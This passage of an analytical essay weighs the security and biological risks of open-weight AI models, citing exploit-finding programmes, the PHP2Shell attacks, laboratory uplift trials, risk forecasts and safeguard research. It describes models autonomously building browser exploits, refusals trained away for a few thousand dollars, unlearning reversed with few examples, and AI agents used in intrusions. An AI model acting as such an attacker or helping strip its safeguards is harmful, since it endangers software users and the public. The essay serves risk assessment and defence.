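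Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. But maintainers had not fixed 455 of the reported flaws, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious ones, for a total of 1,282. If the 75 repairs took six weeks, clearing the rest at the same pace would take about two years, while the head start lasted less than five months.

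The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he found it strange that so few flaws had been patched, objected that Anthropic would not release details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about the details is fair, because outsiders could not check most of the 10,000 flaws, but publishing unpatched ones would have helped attackers.

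Z.ai gave selected security partners a second, much shorter head start by delaying the publication of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. According to Axios, the company claimed that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws. A week after the release, the blogger jyn warned in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could now run the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash day and night to attack real services.

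### Lambert's argument of 6 October

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was much less worried. In April he had criticised the alarm about open-weight models in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, though he admitted that the risk to computer networks was more tangible than earlier fears. On 6 October, 39 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, he wrote, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. In his view, people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted that current models would cripple computer infrastructure, and were "set up to be wrong".

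The warnings Lambert had in mind were not very strong. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written only that the fallout "could be severe". Even Wiblin was talking about Mythos in April, when defenders had not had time to repair anything. GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of Glasswing, so a quiet September is poor evidence about what would have happened in April, when defenders were unprepared.

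Thirty-nine days is also a short time. If disasters happen at random, on average once every T days, the chance of seeing none in t days is

e^(−t/T)

With t = 39, the chance of seeing no disaster is 0.4% if disasters happen once a week on average, 27% if once a month and 65% if once every three months. Lambert therefore had good evidence against weekly disasters but very little against quarterly ones. The effective test period was even shorter, because attackers needed time to set up the model and victims often take days to notice an intrusion.

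### The flaws and attacks of October

Two weeks later there was so much bad security news that some experts called the month "Black October". The name covers both flaws that researchers disclosed and actual attacks, which the table lists separately. Some of the table's entries come from Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written digest of a newsletter, so those details may be unreliable.

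| Incident | What happened | AI's known part | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Researchers disclosed two flaws; attacks followed | Closed models helped find them | Some reported break-ins; many sites went offline as a precaution |
| GitLab | The company disclosed a flaw; an attack followed | Unclear | Attack on Alpine Linux's server |
| eMudhra, which issued security certificates | A researcher exposed weak keys | Claude reportedly broke them | The company is leaving the business |
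| LiteLLM, a software package | Somebody published a version that steals passwords | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zeabur, a hosting service | Attack on 321,810 accounts | Unclear | The company is closing |
| ConnectWise | Attack by Storm-0940 | ARTEX agents, with people setting the goals | Apparent success at more than 300 tenants |

PHP2Shell is a pair of old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. It can let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Two security companies found the flaws separately using AI models. Calif was working as part of an OpenAI programme, and Wiz belongs to Google. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed. Auditors had already noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit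 it, so AI's contribution there was to show that the flaw was dangerous.

The researchers had agreed to say nothing about the flaws until 22 October. On 20 October someone revealed on a discussion site that the flaws existed, and PHP moved its fix forward to 21 October, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Even a leak without technical details can help attackers now. In September, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Some attackers may not have needed the leak, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October.

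Of the roughly 1.5 million internet-facing servers that reported their PHP version, about 884,000 (59%) were also running one that PHP's developers no longer supported. The developers normally fix only supported versions, but OffSeq, a security tracking service, lists emergency patches for three older versions as well. The patches help only if server owners install them, and people who run outdated software are probably the least likely to do so.

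The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but by 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On 24 October, attackers ran 35 commands on three decoy servers that a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity had set up to study them. He warned that his configuration made the attack easier. On 26 October, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are using and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them.

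Reports of real victims are fewer and less certain. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the Israeli security company Dream, attackers used a chain of flaws to take full control of 25 servers, some linked to the American government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) apparently describes the same attacks, but reports 24 affected firewalls in four countries and links the attackers to China.

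Unit 42 also had to withdraw its most striking case, a report that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency and reached password data within two hours, with signs of an AI agent at work. It later said that it could not confirm how the attackers had got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The intrusion did happen and may have been AI-assisted, but it is not evidence about PHP2Shell.

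SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the head of threat intelligence at the security company watchTowr answered "a firm 'No'" when asked whether anyone was exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. The chief executive of another company, Trail of Bits, said that it had built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, which it kept private. So mass attacks were probably possible, but the people known to have the means did not want to carry them out.

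Defenders caused the most visible disruption by taking their own websites offline. They included Japanese banks, parts of the British government and the art site DeviantArt. Hospitals had similarly shut down their own email during WannaCry. A malicious AI might therefore cause a lot of disruption without getting into many systems, particularly if people cannot tell which warnings are real.

The flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code, let strangers run their own code on its servers and got the highest possible severity rating. Arghire (2026) reports in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* that by 30 October attackers had used it against Alpine Linux, a free operating system. A successful attack on a software project can be more serious than one on an ordinary company, because the attackers may be able to tamper with programs that other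 people install. Lambert cites the flaw as a sign that AI's risks were starting to materialise, but its timing alone is weak evidence that AI found it.

Criminals were also carrying out AI-assisted attacks unrelated to the disclosure of these flaws. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes ransomware criminals who used AI workflows, with a person approving the steps, to target an estimated 62 organisations, not all of which were necessarily victims.

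In November, another PHP flaw reopened the attack route that the October patches had closed (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*). On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The small number of known victims does not settle this, because fast patching may have kept the number low.

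### Epoch AI's test of the patch gap

PHP2Shell became dangerous to everyone when its fix came out, because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. The problem is worse for Firefox users because Mozilla develops the browser in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before users can install it. Mozilla labels such changes as ordinary improvements and normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for months, but anyone can read the code.

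In the study Epoch AI published on 29 October, Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this. They gave it a version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the information public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone. Within the 48-hour limit, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on every version they tried, the fastest in 12 hours. If someone opened the resulting web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Ament and colleagues described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

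The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox experiments, including building a realistic test environment. It spent around another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

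Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code. Epoch AI showed that people no longer need a closed model to do this, at least for Firefox.

**Days of exposure.** The time for which a user is exposed depends on how long the attacker needs as well as on the patch gap:

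days exposed = days from public fix to installation − days needed to build the exploit

If the result is negative, the user is safe from this kind of attack. The Firefox rows below assume, for illustration, that a fix is public for seven days before it ships and that the user installs it two days later. The Windows rows use figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, which reports that Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to reach 90% of registered devices and eleven days to force a restart.

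| Case | From public fix to installation | Building the exploit | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, exploit takes three weeks | 9 days | 21 days | 0 |
| Firefox, exploit takes 48 hours | 9 days | 2 days | 7 |
| Firefox, exploit takes 12 hours | 9 days | 0.5 days | 8.5 |
| Firefox, Mozilla hides the fix until it ships | 2 days | 2 days | 0 |
| Windows, device updates on day 7 | 7 days | 2 days | 5 |
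| Windows, device updates on day 11 | 11 days | 2 days | 9 |

A gap of nine days was harmless if attackers needed three weeks, but the same gap becomes dangerous if they can attack in less than nine days. The Windows rows are still hypothetical for open-weight models because Epoch AI did not test GLM-5.3 on Windows.

The study's dates give a more realistic figure for Firefox. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the six versions as 156.0 to 158.0.1. Together, they were current for about 40 days. If an attacker had started work on the day each version came out and had always needed 48 hours, they would have lacked a working exploit for 12 of those days. Even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for the other 28. If each exploit had taken 12 hours, that person would have been exposed for 37 days. Once the attacker had a working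 setup, the six exploits would have cost $6,000.

Installing updates faster could not have protected this person, because no update contained the fix yet. Weekly releases, which Mozilla has adopted, would not help much either, since these six versions already lasted less than a week each on average. Hiding fixes until they ship would help more. Ament and colleagues recommend this, as well as moving fixes out of test versions faster.

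As Lambert points out, an attacker who has an exploit still has to get people to visit the page. Somebody who breaks into a popular website could reach many people, far more than somebody who sends links to strangers.

### Lambert's revision

Lambert returned to his argument on 30 October and largely stood by it, though he wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He had come to doubt the word "fine", because the industry was being forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted a new era of instability. He wrote that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products. When a report said that emergency security teams were under strain, he took it as a sign that the system was working.

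This is a reasonable revision, but what happened in October supports it less than the timing suggests. Researchers had found PHP2Shell with closed models, so there would have been the same flaws and panic without GLM-5.3. The Epoch AI study was better evidence against his earlier position, because it showed an open-weight model doing something dangerous that defenders were not ready for.

### Who gains more from AI?

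The security researcher Joshua Saxe had made the most direct argument for optimism in July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He argues that defenders have more people and processors than attackers, and that they control the software and can check it with AI before releasing it. He also argues that defenders have a stronger motive to adopt AI, because they are losing and need something better, while a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation and has little reason to change its methods. He notes that AI has been able to help with scams for several years without transforming crime.

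Saxe's argument about motives is convincing for skilled attackers but much less so for unskilled ones, who may gain a great deal from AI because they could not break in before. His earlier post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, warned that attackers could now run long operations on their own hardware, where no developer could watch them. He concluded that defenders should get the best models too, since restrictions would no longer keep strong AI away from attackers.

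There is some evidence that restrictions hurt defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, and it used GLM-5.2 instead. Refusals can stop a defender who explains the situation honestly while letting through an attacker who lies.

The main objection to Saxe is that finding a flaw is much faster than getting a repair installed. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made this point in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026), saying that AI makes old flaws easier to find and exploit but that defence has not become faster. The Glasswing figures support Yang, because even people with an early, powerful model and good intentions found flaws far faster than maintainers could repair them.

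Yang thinks the imbalance may be temporary, since AI could eventually install urgent patches without interrupting a website. Repairs are already faster where one organisation controls the whole process. Companies used another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster mainly because the companies were fixing their own code. Hospitals and small businesses mostly run other people's software, so they have to wait for a patch and then install it.

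Saxe's best point is that if a developer finds a flaw before releasing the software, there is no patch gap, because no user has the faulty version. This could give defenders a lasting advantage in new software. Old software is the harder problem, and PHP2Shell shows that serious flaws can remain in it for over a decade.

### What these months can show about containment

GLM-5.3 was only one of many changes in these months. GLM-5.2 had come out in June and ARTEX in July, closed models kept improving, and Moonshot published the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A rise in the number of disclosed flaws can also be a sign of better defence. Glasswing and similar programmes were finding flaws throughout, so the number would probably have risen even if no criminal had used an open-weight model.

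Attackers were already fast before they had GLM-5.3. In July, about six weeks before Z.ai published the model's weights, they mass-exploited two WordPress flaws within 48 hours of the patch. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild* recorded more than 11,500 sessions from 241 addresses in four days, though only a handful of those addresses attempted a full site takeover. PHP2Shell came three months later, when both sides had better models, yet it led to no known mass exploitation in its first week. How hard a flaw is to exploit evidently still matters a great deal.

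To isolate GLM-5.3's effect, researchers would need to know which models attackers, including careful ones, used before and after 28 August. Those records are the least likely to become public. Without them, researchers can't attribute either a rise in attacks or the lack of one to GLM-5.3.

By 3 December, GLM-5.3 had been freely available for 97 days, and no publicly known attack had crippled essential services across a country. This is strong evidence against the view that releasing such a model leads almost immediately to collapse, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If one happened every ten years on average, the same formula as before gives a 97% chance that 97 days would pass without one.

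Defenders also had advantages that they may not have next time. They had months to prepare for this level of ability, and the people who found PHP2Shell reported it instead of using it. As far as anyone knows, the attackers wanted money, access or information. Nobody is known to have released an agent running on GLM-5.3 and told it to do as much damage as possible, so defenders have not yet had to contain one.

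## Biological harm in human trials and expert forecasts

Once PHP's developers had published a fix for PHP2Shell, server owners could install it in minutes, but medicine has no response that fast. People can pass on an infection before they feel ill, and doctors may need weeks to notice that a few ordinary-looking cases are connected. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. The fastest new vaccines ever developed, those against Covid-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals, and much of the world waited far longer for doses.

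The antivirus model therefore works poorly for biology. A vaccine does little for people who are already ill, and a person can't be restored from a backup as a computer can. AI could speed up vaccine design, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take most of the time. Isolation and masks work immediately, as disconnecting a network does, but a society can't sustain isolation for long.

Biological attacks are also harder to carry out than cyberattacks, because making a pathogen takes equipment, materials and practical skill, whereas an exploit works as soon as somebody runs it. The danger from an AI without safeguards therefore depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it. Researchers have tried to measure uplift by having volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks.

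### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial resembles a deliberate release more closely than a test of ordinary chatbots would.

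Participants each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Their tasks resembled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, or about a month of full-time work.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
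| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row is one person. The 95% margin of error runs from the AI group doing about a quarter as well as the other group to doing 2.6 times as well. The difference in cell growing just missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants but met it among the regular attenders. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

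Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are strong evidence that novices with mid-2025 models did not succeed 40% of the time, but they can't rule out that AI doubled a very low success rate. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

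### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the AI had often been wrong. Another explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and can hardly put into words. If that is the obstacle, better models won't help much.

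The DNA task began with choosing pieces of DNA, which people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested extra pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four combined the right pieces in the wrong way. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had used the right pieces in the right way and then done equally well in the laboratory, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful in their laboratory work.

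Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. The trial may therefore be out of date, and no published laboratory trial of similar size has used newer models.

Other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump together skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while solving an undocumented problem takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks, so skills that are learnable individually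 can still be a serious obstacle together.

### Why written tests look more alarming

AI already outperforms most virology experts on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities (METR, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the same test, against an expert average of 0.221.

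Novices with AI also do very well on written problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biology training eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices sometimes discarded good answers.

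A written test differs from laboratory work in ways that favour the AI. An expert has already chosen the question and worded it precisely, and the test ends when the model answers. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the reply and act on it, then do the same at the next step. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one.

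The ability to judge the model's replies may be the most important of these differences. When biologists tested Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, they rated its help a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. They also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten, guesses presented as figures, and overly optimistic plans that the model revised as soon as someone challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, while others carried them forward.

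People with some training may therefore gain the most from an AI without safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests the same about people with basic university-level biology. This is a large group, since American universities alone award well over 100,000 degrees in biology and related sciences a year. Nearly all the laboratory evidence is about novices, so it might not cover the first people whom AI makes dangerous.

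### Newer and smaller trials

The British government's results are more worrying than Active Site's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The fivefold figure is about writing plans, so it doesn't contradict the Active Site trial, in which the AI group also did better at the start.

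Amazon found much less uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, using either an unreleased Amazon model or an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used. The model's uplift counted as "material" only if it improved a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The biological part, which had 139 participants, did not meet this standard; only the radiological part did. Because the standard is demanding, the model may still have improved the biological plans by a smaller amount.

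The experts who were more sceptical of the AI-assisted biology plans gave them an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, defined as at least 100. If that figure were right, about 26 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. But nobody carried out the plans, and expert guesses about such small chances are not very reliable.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned with either the company's new Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is weak support for that conclusion because the sample was very small, one result was extreme, and especially because the trial was designed to find out which model helps more. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

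### OpenAI's worst case

A skilled attacker could also train a downloaded model to be more harmful. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it to be as harmful as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge of AI and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals, with little loss of general ability, and then trained it further on biology while giving it access to the web.

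The resulting model answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's closed o3 model did better on all but one of the company's own biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

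Wallace and colleagues also compared it with three other open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Biology test | How the harm-trained gpt-oss compared |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Questions about laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | No clear difference from any of the three |
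| Troubleshooting | Clearly better than all three |

The other three models did not get the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. A smaller lead would support OpenAI's decision to release it, because the release would have added even less to what attackers could already download. But the other models were also probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, and nobody had done a similar study of them. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, a series of small, defensible steps can lead to a model that nobody would have released in one go.

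Open-weight models may soon reach "High" capability. Anthropic can't say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, so it treats the model as if it could and relies on filters and access controls. If open-weight models lag in biology by four to seven months, as UK AISI found they do in hacking, one could match Mythos 5.1 between January and April 2027 without those filters.

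### What forecasters expect

Trials can't measure how likely an epidemic is, because that also depends on how many people want to cause one and what other obstacles they face. The only estimates of this likelihood are forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

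The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The experts expected the risk to fall back to about 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and DNA manufacturers had to screen orders for anything dangerous. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.4% adds up to about 4%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

Participants expected AI to take until 2030 to reach some of these capabilities. But the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already matched the virologists, according to the institute's post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The harm-trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average in SecureBio's tests, so by August 2025 a rich and skilled attacker could probably have made a model without safeguards that came close to meeting the survey's condition.

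The Active Site trial gives a reason to doubt that the risk therefore rose fivefold. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Specialists seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much an AI that could pass them would help a beginner in the lab.

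*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, calculates the risk from lone attackers instead of asking people to estimate it directly. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a fairly complex pathogen and also helps them plan an attack. The table shows the report's results next to those of the two surveys.

| Source | Assumption | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
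|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, experts | Baseline | 0.3% |
| | AI matches top virologists | 1.5% |
| | The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | About 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before the trial's result | 0.3% |
| | After it | 0.2% |
| | A later trial finds 25% success with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| | A later trial finds 50% success | 1.3% |
| GovAI model, lone attackers only | Without the extra help from AI | 0.15% |
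| | With it | 1.0% |

The GovAI increase is 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The Active Site trial doesn't rule out GovAI's assumption about skills. At the upper end of the trial's margin of error, about 17% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, nearly 11 percentage points more than without it. But those tasks were easier than making a dangerous pathogen, and the participants were not graduates.

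These figures are all imprecise. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Their definition also included accidental laboratory leaks, so some of the baseline doesn't come from deliberate attacks. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is about 12,000 times smaller than the devastation in Bostrom's argument, so we could learn little about the very worst cases even from a good estimate of its likelihood.

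The experts' answers imply a yearly risk between 0.4% and 1.5% for an AI without safeguards, because such a model removes one of the two protections but DNA manufacturers can still check orders, whether or not an AI helped to write them. Much of the protection would then depend on that check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that met some of the criteria for evading it, though rarely in a form that would also work.

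## Measures tried against spread and harm

A DNA manufacturer can check an order without knowing which AI, if any, helped the customer write it. Most other countermeasures need somebody's cooperation, such as a developer who filters its training data, a website that removes dangerous files, or a company that checks who rents its processors. People who want to do harm won't cooperate, so each measure should be judged by whether it still works against them. That often depends on where they got their model. A malicious developer who trains a model from scratch can ignore every safeguard, but someone who downloads a model has to start from what its original developer built.

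### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers who filter training data reason that a model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models substantially resisted learning it, and withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

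That is a big improvement on other methods, but the attack was cheap. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token, which gives

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A data-centre processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish the training in about nine hours. At the rental price of $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues quote, this would cost less than $20. Casper and colleagues similarly say that attacks with thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether collecting the right text would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the training.

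Attackers can also supply the missing knowledge along with the question. A filtered model answered questions about biological threats well when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. An agent with a web browser could search for such texts itself, though a model that knows nothing about a subject may choose poorly what to read. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

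The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. Filtering was less effective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found that it made little difference. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because the same knowledge helps programmers repair software. The best evidence so far on whether filtering can separate the two uses comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit flaws kept rising during later training. The company traced this to security material in the training data and to security exercises, removed both, and kept the general programming tasks.

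Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
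|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57 points over its predecessor. Filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro had three attempts at each task, but an attacker could make up the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the unfiltered version would succeed in 54% of single attempts and the released version in 43%. The released version would then need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered version's success rate with three.

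Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that push the limits of hacking ability, and by its own numbers it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher. But attackers therefore lost very little, because they could download DeepSeek's model instead. The test is Moonshot's own, and nobody outside the company can check it. It must differ a lot from Anthropic's exploit test, in which V4.1-Flash built hardly any complete exploits. UK AISI later found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which is another sign that the filtering did not leave the model weak.

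Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how much it would cost to train the missing skill back in. A rich attacker could presumably do this, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker reports that a week after Moonshot published the weights, Hugging Face was already hosting a version advertised as unrestricted.

### Safeguards built to resist tampering

Since ordinary refusal training is so easy to undo, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive an attacker who has the model's weights. One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cites several studies in which attackers reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. That is far too few to teach a model a difficult subject, so the knowledge was probably still there and unlearning had only made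 it harder to reach.

Other methods train the model against simulated tampering. Their developers often report that the safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack these kinds of safeguards, the best last several hundred training steps. The difference is unsurprising, because a team testing its own defence tends to try the attacks it prepared for. Methods that last longer usually make the model noticeably worse at everything else.

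Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard in a downloaded model, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive. Altering GLM-5.3 cost a few thousand dollars. A safeguard that raised the cost to several million would exclude nearly everyone until someone who could afford the attack shared the altered weights.

The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It also calls for developers to test each model before publishing it by retraining it to be harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer of a frontier open-weight model that had reported such a test.

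### Delays, partial releases and licences

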